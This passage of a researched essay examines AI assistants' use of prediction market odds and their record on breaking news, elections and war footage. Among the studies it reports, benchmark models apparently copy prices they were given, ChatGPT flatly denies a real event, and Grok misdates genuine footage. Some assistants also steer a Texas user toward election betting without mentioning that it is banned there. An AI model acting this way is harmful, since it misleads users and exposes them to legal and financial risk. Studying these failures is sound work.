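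ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the largest sources of evidence. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the prompt normally includes the crowd's forecast from ten days before the answers are due. The institute also runs its own set of models without the crowd's forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, compares results with and without it. The table gives ForecastBench's results as approximate Brier scores, converted from the benchmark's current index.

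| Experiment | Model not shown the forecast | Model shown the forecast | Price or crowd forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, no search | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| Alur and colleagues, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.096 |
| Kim and colleagues, news and transcripts | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| ForecastBench's own runs | 0.235 | 0.102 | 0.085 |
| Alur and colleagues, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.096 |

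In the first four rows, the models adjusted the market price given in their prompts, and on average the adjustment made the forecast less accurate. Only the Bridgewater system with search improved on the price it received. According to Dominus, 204 of the 273 entries on ForecastBench's main leaderboard in August 2026 would have scored at least as well by submitting the price from the prompt.

Some models come close to copying market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard were within half a point of the market price.

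This resemblance doesn't prove that a model copied. About half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and two competent forecasters working separately would often agree that closely on those. Some entrants may also have looked up newer prices themselves.

An assistant that has seen a market price cannot offer its own similar estimate as a second opinion. If the market price implies 70% and the assistant also estimates about 70%, its estimate may only be repeating the price.

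*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested how much a model's forecast improves on a prediction made from the market price alone. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price, added a model's forecast, and measured how much more probability the formula then gave to what happened. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, the average increase was about 0.1%, and newer models added no more than older ones. The increase was about 9% for a group of human superforecasters.

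This result is much less encouraging than Tiwari's, though in both a typical model adds little to a good price. Tiwari and colleagues combined four models, which may have cancelled some of their errors, and learned separate weights for each source. The figure for superforecasters comes from a single round with 56 market questions, so its size is very uncertain. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems. Entries that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more than the benchmark's standard runs, but the researchers call that signal fragile.

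### Models against expert forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions. Models have improved quickly. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the leading model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026.

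The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered once. The institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with models that later answered different questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although discussion and updating are central to how they work. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

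Both groups could also see the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions from their round that have since resolved, beating the 0.100 scored by prices from the day their forecasts were due. Dominus found that Cassi's system beat the price by a similar margin. The test had 527 entries, so chance alone would produce a couple of apparent successes, and none is a clear win after a correction for the number of entries. But other people had singled out these two before the analysis, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

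Results for ordinary chatbots are weaker, and an assistant used during a live event is more likely to resemble an ordinary chatbot than a specialised forecasting system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, off-the-shelf models on the forecasting site Metaculus were approaching the accuracy of the site's community as of May 2026 but were still far behind its professional forecasters. Models without search do much worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that their Brier scores were about twice those of Manifold prices from the same dates. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on recent Polymarket questions. Given only the question, the models scored 0.183 to 0.192, barely better than the 0.216 for always giving the overall frequency of Yes, and the newer versions were no more accurate than the older ones.

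Other outside forecasts can be a better starting point than a market price. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined market prices with FluSight, an ensemble of influenza forecasts, and found that the best weight on the market was zero. The study covered only 16 markets, but an assistant answering a question about an outbreak should still look for an epidemiological forecast before relying on a price.

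### What happens in the first hours

None of these experiments tests a combined forecast in the first hours of a crisis. Kim and colleagues made their forecasts a week before a scheduled call. ForecastBench's prices are ten days old by the time the forecasts are due. Alur and colleagues left out markets open for less than a week, which would exclude contracts that an exchange opens in response to a rumour. Tao and colleagues collected evidence every two days, stopped before the event began, and left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, trained a model to predict how Kalshi and Polymarket prices respond to news, but they used only one closing price a day.

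The closest study is *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), which compared forecasts from ten models with search to the prices of 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. The models did not see the prices. At the first point, typically about a day after the market opened, four models were more accurate than the price. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a Brier score 17% lower than the market's. Just before closing, Claude's score was 83% higher than the market's, and every other model was also much less accurate than the market.

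When a contract on a leader's death opens during a rumour, its newness favours the model. But the contract is also political, and all ten models did worse than the market on politics. Seven of them did worse on that subject with web search than without it. Such a contract also usually has a low price. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it did better than the market only 20% of the time at prices below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 81% at prices between 40 and 60 cents. The study gives no margins of error for these figures, and each group contains several forecasts about the same markets.

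Lee and colleagues measured time from the market's opening, which may not coincide with news. An exchange can open a contract on a quiet day, and relevant news can break months later. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model or a price responds better to a report that appeared ten minutes ago.

Weights learned on ordinary days could make the combined forecast badly wrong at such a moment. In the earlier case, a contract last traded at 50 cents before the leader appeared on live television, and the right answer was the assistant's own 2%. Giving the assistant's forecast a weight of 0.03, as in Tiwari's busiest markets, would produce a combined forecast of 48.6%. The weight of 0.33 from the Bridgewater study would still produce 34%.

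If traders have seen a broadcast that the search tool has not yet indexed, the price deserves almost all the weight, even in a thin market. To learn weights for these cases, researchers would need data from many past crises, including the time of each report and trade. They would also need to score answers to "Has it happened?" separately from forecasts of what the contract will pay.

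## How deployed assistants have handled live events

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, asked AI assistants about the operation. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and said any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), in Columbia Journalism Review, recounts the test and examines what went wrong.

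### A strong prior and no search

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Based only on what the model had learned by then, a raid that ended with Maduro in US custody was very unlikely, so a low prior was reasonable. Suppose the odds of a capture start at 1 to 1,000, and people are 20 times as likely to ask about a capture if one has happened. The question alone raises the odds to 20 to 1,000, or about 2%. One agency report with a likelihood ratio of 200 would then raise the probability to 80%, and a second, independent report would raise it to 99.9%. A search that morning would have found many reports.

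ChatGPT was wrong to turn a low prior into a flat denial. Its training data ended in September 2024, so it would contain nothing about a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place. The lack of any mention therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it was not evidence against the raid. Without search, ChatGPT could justifiably say only that the capture seemed unlikely and that it had no way to check.

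WIRED called such answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center disagrees, because ChatGPT can search the web. When the center's researchers asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

According to the Tow Center, assistants don't search for every question because searching costs money and delays the answer. Software decides from a question's wording and context whether to search, and the companies do not disclose how it decides. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the answer. The Tow Center considers it a product defect when an assistant fails to search on a plain question about current events. That seems fair, since these companies advertise live search.

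An assistant that considers how plausible a claim sounds when deciding whether to search will tend to skip the search when the user most needs one. A question about Maduro's capture would have looked like a conspiracy theory until the morning it happened. It would be safer for the assistant to ask whether the answer could have changed since its knowledge cutoff, which is always possible for the whereabouts of a head of state.

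Even with search, ChatGPT did not always confirm true news. Republic World (2026) asked several assistants on 5 January whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it, while ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented them as speculative. Fake photographs of the arrest justified caution about images, but by then there was no good reason to doubt that the arrest had happened.

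### Two weeks of same-day news

A few questions about one event can't show how often assistants fail. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six assistants every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, a program collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and a model wrote 25 questions for each service about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. The 2,100 questions each had five possible answers. All six assistants had their developers' own search tools and answered on the same day.

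| Assistant | Correct, all services | Correct, Hindi | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

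The accuracy in the first column is impressive for news that was a few hours old, but much of it depended on search. On the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, assistants other than GPT-4o mini answered 89% to 97% correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Grok's errors rose from about one a day with search to twelve without it, out of 25 daily questions.

Random guessing would score 20%, so the models' background knowledge evidently helped even without a search. Many of the stories were new developments in familiar situations, where such knowledge helps to pick the most likely answer. It helps much less with surprises, and in Maduro's case it made the wrong answer seem more likely.

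Every question in the test stated the date, and the instructions asked for citations. Both probably made the models more likely to search, so mistakes like ChatGPT's denial would be more common in ordinary use than in the test.

The test questions also came with five possible answers, which users don't supply. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Gemini 3 Pro dropped 11 points and GPT-4o mini dropped 22. The graders counted "I could not find" as wrong, so some of the drop comes from such answers, which harm users far less than a wrong figure does.

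An earlier study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), built on a previous BBC study and judged whole answers instead of single facts. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem, a third had serious problems with sourcing, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, including outdated information.

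The two studies' questions and marking differed too much to establish a trend in either direction, so the gap between about 50% and over 90% a few months later is not evidence of a jump. The journalists also marked answers down for missing context and for presenting opinion as fact, which multiple-choice questions can't measure. The fifth of answers with major inaccuracies is the closer comparison, and it is no worse than the 30% of free responses that Suzgun's graders marked wrong.

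### The right answer to a different question

Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases the assistant had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the same subject that gave different details. It had misread the right source in only 3.3%. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate, but the assistants clearly had more trouble finding the right source than understanding it.

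GPT-5 was asked how many children were among the nine people killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BBC had reported six, but GPT-5 answered five, citing People magazine, and did not mention that other reports differed. Counts often change in the days after an attack, so an assistant needs to say when its source was published.

An assistant can also see a conflict between sources where none exists. Asked about the budget of a Canadian television series, Claude found two outlets that put it at under C$5 million an episode, one at just under C$3 million and one at about $3.6 million. It chose C$3.6 million because that figure was the most specific. The BBC's article gives C$5 million and US$3.6 million as the same amount. Claude had misread a US dollar figure as Canadian dollars, and three of the four sources probably agreed.

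Every assistant scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When a question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English sources gave 10% to 12%. Part of the gap has other causes, since BBC Hindi publishes more local stories and the researchers sent all their queries from the United States, which may have favoured English results. Someone following a crisis in India in Hindi should still expect more mistakes than the assistants' English scores suggest.

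Asking a second assistant is a weaker check than it seems, because two assistants that agree may have found the same unsuitable page. The same wrong answers to Hindi questions recurred across products from all four companies, probably because their searches had similar gaps.

Frequent citation did not guarantee accuracy either. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited the least often and ranked third. Three of the six assistants almost never cited the BBC, though all the questions came from its reporting. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, so companies that respect its rules have to rely on other outlets. When an assistant doesn't cite the BBC, users lose a useful clue about whether two reports have the same origin.

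### Accepting what the user got wrong

The right-hand columns of the table come from a smaller test of 100 altered questions for each of four assistants. In one case, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked instead for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation". The researchers added a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer. An assistant had to reject the mistaken premise or work out the real facts despite it.

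The four assistants scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days, but between 19% and 70% on questions altered to include a false premise. GPT-5 did barely better than chance on the altered questions and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Assistants that noticed more false premises did not necessarily answer more questions correctly. Grok had the best score even though it noticed only 59% of the false premises, because its searches often led it to the right facts anyway. Claude noticed 78% but still chose a wrong option in more than half of the questions. During a rumour, noticing a false premise and then choosing a wrong answer is probably less harmful than missing the premise, as long as the final answer tells the user about the problem. For example, someone who asks when a living president's funeral will be mainly needs to learn that the president is alive.

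Many of the altered details were far subtler than a false death. A user who hears "53%" attributed to the wrong organisation is misled only slightly. The researchers treat the results as a probe of the assistants' limits, since the test covered four days of English questions with errors they had designed.

An assistant that rejected every surprising premise would also have scored well on these questions, but it would have denied Maduro's capture. OpenAI's products made both mistakes within two months, denying a true event in January and accepting false details in February. Instructions to be more sceptical would lead an assistant to accept fewer false details but deny more true events. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, and a test that measures only one cannot show whether a developer has reduced both.

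### Grok in two wars

Many people now check breaking news by tagging Grok, the assistant built into X, under a post. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform. Because the replies are public, researchers can see what an assistant told people during an event.

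*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half concerned misinformation and verification. An AI-generated video that purported to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport had 6.8 million views. Its uploader dared people to ask Grok whether it was genuine, and Grok replied to such requests 312 times.

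At first, 31% of Grok's replies said that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% said it showed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory replies within the same minute. If a third of replies confirm a video, two users who each get a random reply will get different verdicts about 45% of the time. A single reply was therefore poor evidence, and a user who asked only once had no way of knowing that.

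The replies improved when X displayed a community note, a correction that users write and rate, under the video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and cited it 67 times when calling the video fake. Some replies still called the video real.

Accurate news reports sometimes made the answers worse. When people asked about another generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CBS News and CNN coverage of real Iranian strikes and concluded that the footage seemed authentic. The reports were good evidence that strikes had taken place, but not of where the video came from. The reverse error is to conclude that an event is a hoax because a photograph of it is fake.

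Grok did better with a claim that had no picture attached. A post seen over four million times said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies about the post, and Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

Eight months later, during the war that began on 28 February 2026, Grok made both kinds of error. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War*, from the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, gives examples.

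| What people asked about | What it really was | Grok's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a bombed school in Minab, Iran | Genuine, from 28 February | A 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan |
| Photographs of rows of new graves | Genuine, for victims in Minab | Jakarta, Indonesia, with other answers at other times |
| Missiles falling on Israel like rain | AI-generated | In English, real footage of Iranian strikes; in Arabic, footage linked to Gaza |
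| Destruction said to be in Israel | An earlier Israeli strike on Gaza | Recent footage from Tehran |

The first two answers make the same mistake about footage as telling a user that Maduro was free. They were wrong that the Minab footage came from somewhere else, and anyone who believed them would have dismissed evidence of a real attack on a school. "This is from somewhere else" is often a good guess, because people reuse old footage in every crisis.

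Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok's guess about what a picture shows is based partly on the words of the question. That would explain why the language changed the answer. Mahadevan recommends asking Grok to describe what is visible or read any text, rather than asking "Is this real?" Grok can also misread text, as it did when it gave the slogan on a pictured missile as "Death to Israel" when the missile carried a different one.

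Factnameh collected striking failures, so its article can't show how common they were. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) looked at a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh and found that some were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in the first six weeks of the war, which gave Grok reliable material to draw on. Grok would have had much less in the first hours after the school was hit.

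### How often doubters are wrong

How sceptical an assistant should be depends partly on how many of the posts that people question are true. In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled 10% of certain common requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 questioned posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true.

This is a count of Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. As a check, the researchers put 600 of the cases to a Perplexity model. Where that model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The two assistants could share mistakes, but nearly all of the questioned posts could be false only if most of Grok's "true" verdicts were wrong. If an assistant assumes a post is false because someone doubts it, the assistant will probably be wrong about half the time.

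Comparisons with human fact-checkers are less favorable but harder to interpret. Wack and Warren cite Renault and colleagues' finding that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts. The professionals agreed with one another on only 59.3%, so Grok's rate may reflect the difficulty of the posts as much as Grok's performance.

Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% cited no evidence. Grok declined to judge 2% of the posts and gave a mixed verdict on another 20%.

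Wack and Warren point out that X never displays community notes saying a post is accurate, though contributors can write them. A displayed note helped Grok to stop confirming a fake video in June 2025, but Grok could not have learned from one that the footage from Minab was real. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a note on display, and where contributors had written any, the first typically came half an hour after someone had asked Grok.

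### Voting advice before the midterms

Two tests before the US midterms of November 2026 found many mistakes in assistants' answers, although elections should be easier to handle than wars because officials publish the deadlines, districts and candidates in advance. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR article, describes a study of seven assistants by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the report. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

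Accuracy depended more on the assistant than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Reporters at The Washington Post asked six assistants to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that 48% of more than 3,000 guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. So about 41% of all the guides gave the right district.

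ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors about districts, mainly because they usually left the district out. Ranking assistants by errors alone would favor those omissions, even though they leave the voter without an answer. ChatGPT also invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed candidates for state office in Wyoming as candidates for the US Senate.

Some errors came from websites that were largely AI-generated. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because a small site, myvotega.com, had made the same mistake. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and has since corrected the page.

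Companies had tried to prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced partnerships with Democracy Works to supply official voting information. Most guides warned that they might contain errors, but the warning often came after hundreds of words of confident detail. Both tests took place before election day, so they do not show how assistants handled the count, when partial results and premature claims of victory would have made the situation more like the other events discussed here.

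### What the audits recorded about market odds

None of these audits reports whether an assistant looked up or quoted a prediction market price. The assistants had little reason to, because the questions were about what was already the case, while most contracts are about what will happen by some deadline. Suzgun's questions were about details that the BBC had already published, Grok's users mostly asked whether a post was true, and the election questions were about dates, districts and names.

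The accounts of the Maduro test don't mention prices either, although people had bet on contracts related to Maduro, allegedly with inside knowledge in one case. An assistant that never searched the web could not have seen those prices.

Suzgun and colleagues have published their data, including the assistants' answers, so anyone could search the citations for Kalshi or Polymarket to see whether assistants sometimes consult markets without being asked. The search would not show whether they use the prices well, because the researchers never asked for a forecast.

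## Should an assistant quote the odds to users?

In July 2026, during the men's football World Cup, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds to people who had asked only about a match. DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* reports that a search for "France vs Spain World Cup" produced a card giving France a 59% chance of reaching the final and Spain 41%. DeFi Rate isn't neutral, since it advertises sign-up bonuses for betting exchanges, but it tested the feature in detail.

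The card was labeled "Source: Kalshi", but users could not click on it, and Kalshi was not among the answer's linked sources, so the answer gave them no way to reach the order book or the resolution rules. Access to the rules matters much more for a contract on a leader being "out" than for one on a semifinal, where everyone knows what advancing means. The odds also differed from Kalshi's own by about one percentage point, which suggests that they did not update in real time. A gap that size is trivial at 59%, but it is half the price of a 2-cent contract.

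### Where market odds already appear

The feature was narrow, and searches for "World Cup winner" or for particular baseball or American football games did not bring up odds. OpenAI links the feature to the World Cup on its help page and says that users cannot place bets through ChatGPT. It does not appear to have since extended the cards to elections or wars.

People can still get political odds by asking for them. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok ten times each in the weeks before the midterms. The user in the test lives in Austin, wants to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asks for the current odds and a place to bet. In 48 of the 50 runs, the assistant directed the user to a prediction market. ChatGPT must have done so in at least eight of its ten runs, so although it does not take bets,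 it usually sends a would-be bettor to someone who does. Because the user asked where to bet, the test does not show whether assistants bring up betting with people who only want the news.

Other companies have gone further than OpenAI. The table shows deals from DeFi Rate's list, with added details from The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* and from Fortune (2026).

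| Company | Exchange | Where the odds appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kalshi | Some World Cup answers in ChatGPT |
| Google | Kalshi and Polymarket | Google Finance and search results |
| CNN, CNBC and Fox News Media | Kalshi | Television and digital news |
| Dow Jones | Polymarket | The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch |
| Bloomberg | Kalshi | The Bloomberg terminal |

Prem and Kshirsagar add that the two exchanges have announced deals with Perplexity and Grok as well. Google's deal began in November 2025 with users who had signed up for early experiments, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. The Associated Press, by contrast, has a deal to supply Kalshi with election results. Mediaite's *AP Announces It’s Teaming Up With Prediction Market Site Kalshi* quotes an AP executive who hopes to reach audiences "where they are".

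These deals make an assistant's job a little harder even if it never opens an exchange's website. A search about a crisis may now return a CNN page and a Fox page that both give an event a 12% chance, with both figures taken from the same Kalshi price.

### What the developers' published rules cover

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps, which are standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* ("Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt", 2026) includes the prompt of 1 September 2026. It instructs the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search, and to suggest a web search. Such an instruction would have ruled out a flat denial like the one ChatGPT gave about Maduro's capture.

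The rule has hardly changed since. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) repeats it in a prompt dated 9 November, for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in May. Fable's prompt also has a sentence, missing from Opus's, that requires the model to say when it can't verify a specific figure it gives. That would cover a market price from its training data.

The Opus prompt shows another way to handle news from after the training cutoff. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Opus 5's training didn't cover this, so Anthropic describes the suspension in the prompt and instructs the model not to deny that it happened. This works for events the developer knows people will ask about, but it can't work for a rumour that started an hour ago.

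Neither prompt mentions prediction markets. For questions such as whether to make a trade, both tell the model to give facts and avoid confident recommendations, which presumably covers bets. The most useful precedent is the rule for when a parent asks for a child's dose of an over-the-counter drug. Opus 5 has to find the product's label through search, and if it can't, it must not give a number from memory. A similar rule for market prices could require the assistant to find the exchange's current page, and not to quote a price from memory if it can't.

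The prompts also don't cover what to do when a search returns conflicting reports. Anthropic may have rules on this that it doesn't publish. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about its instructions, Claude described separate blocks on web search and citations that the app adds when those tools are on. A model's account of its own prompt is imperfect evidence, but such instructions very likely exist.

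OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, while other defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context. An earlier version put "Express uncertainty" in the more flexible group, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. If that is still so, a user who seems to want a one-line answer might get a market's percentage without the caveats.

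OpenAI also points out that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. The World Cup card looks like a product feature, so it is unclear whether the Spec's rules apply to it. The card's help page is the only one of these published texts that deals with market odds. It covers labelling, the World Cup and the ban on placing bets, but not thin markets, old prices or contracts that don't match the user's question.

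### The case for giving users the price

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has made the case for quoting odds most often. In Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025), he argues that newsrooms have traditionally explained what has happened or is happening, and that market data can help audiences judge what may happen next. He also says that markets "cut through polarization" because real money backs them (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Google also appeals to the "wisdom of the crowds", and suggests asking its finance search what GDP growth will be.

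Mansour sells the product, but an assistant has good reasons of its own to quote prices. A market price is public and timestamped, so users can look it up and see whether it has changed, which they can't do with the assistant's private estimate, and that estimate may differ in the next conversation. The price is also usually a better forecast than an ordinary assistant's, at least in well-traded markets on ordinary days. If the assistant would have said 40% and the market is at 8%, it has reason to search again before answering, and the user may want to know about the gap.

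It is less certain how many people's views a price combines. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, an advocacy group, examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races and found that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket (summarized in *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). The group's full briefing, *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), reports that the ten largest wallets had bet on 91% of the races. In it, the group urges people to treat the prices with caution.

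A few well-informed people with a lot of money can produce an accurate price, and the group acknowledges that the top bettors might turn out to be very good forecasters. But their bets don't show what the public believes, so an assistant would be wrong to introduce the price with "people think" or "the crowd expects". It could say "traders' bets imply" instead, which is accurate however many traders there are.

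People who don't bet can still use market odds to plan around uncertain events. For example, someone flying next week to a region where a war may start has a use for the probability, even with no interest in the contract. *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things* (Dellinger, 2026), a Gizmodo article, argues that the data have little informational purpose apart from betting. Kalshi would presumably reply that about 75% of its visitors never trade, a figure that both Quartz and Fortune report. That is a weaker answer than people's need to plan, because the figure is Kalshi's own and some of those visitors may be deciding whether to bet.

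### How people read a percentage

A correct probability can still mislead. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and reduced voting.

A reader who takes a candidate's chance of winning for something like a share of the vote will imagine a landslide when the race is close. For example, if a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of a two-way vote, with a standard error of two points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 84%.

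*Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, an Associated Press story (Levy, 2026), reports that election officials worry long odds could discourage people from voting or influence fundraising. This seems a weak reason for assistants to withhold odds, since polls and statistical forecasts could have the same effects and few people would want assistants to hide those. The worry is a better reason to give the expected vote share alongside the chance of winning.

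When a leader is rumoured to have died, the most likely misreading is to mistake a year-end forecast for the chance that the leader is already dead. The election experiments did not test this, so it is unknown how many people would make the mistake. Readers may also think a figure such as 11.5% is precise when the bid and the ask are several cents apart.

### Gambling and commercial ties

Dellinger's main complaint is about gambling. The article cites a study of Polymarket in which about 70% of accounts had lost money overall since 2022 and the top 1% of users had taken 77% of the winnings. According to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*, city lawmakers allege that four prediction-market companies use deceptive marketing and target young adults. If ChatGPT, with more than a billion weekly users by The Next Web's count, displays Kalshi's name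 beside a football fixture, some people who had never heard of the exchange will look for it.

OpenAI says the odds are for information only. That is a reasonable defence of showing a percentage with an unclickable label, but it would not cover the answers in the Texas test. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas, and all five assistants mentioned this when Prem and Kshirsagar asked about the law directly. When the user asked where to bet, fewer than half of the answers mentioned the ban, and 37 of 50 presented the exchange as a lawful option, sometimes with a caveat. Kalshi and Polymarket may be lawful there if federal law overrides the state's. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far the federal law reaches, and Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the Texas ban should be treated as in force until a court rules otherwise.

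An assistant can quote the odds without linking to the exchange. Leaving out the link protects people from the promotion but also stops them from checking the price, because the page with the order book and the resolution rules is usually also the page with the button for placing a bet. An assistant that leaves out the link should therefore give the exchange, the time of the quoted odds, and what makes the contract pay in its own answer. ChatGPT's card gave only the exchange.

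Commercial ties are harder to judge because the companies have disclosed so little. OpenAI and Kalshi declined to comment to the New York Times, which broke the story, and neither has said whether one paid the other. Dellinger notes that OpenAI's policy is to put ads below the response and label them as sponsored, so the company apparently doesn't regard the odds as an ad. OpenAI has also committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

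A payment could affect how often users see odds, and which exchange's odds they see when two exchanges disagree, as they often did before the 2024 election. It would not make Kalshi's price wrong. The label "Source: Kalshi" identifies where the number came from, but not whether the developer has a financial arrangement with the exchange. It is hard to think of a good reason to omit that, since disclosing it would take only a few more words.

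### Manipulation, death and war

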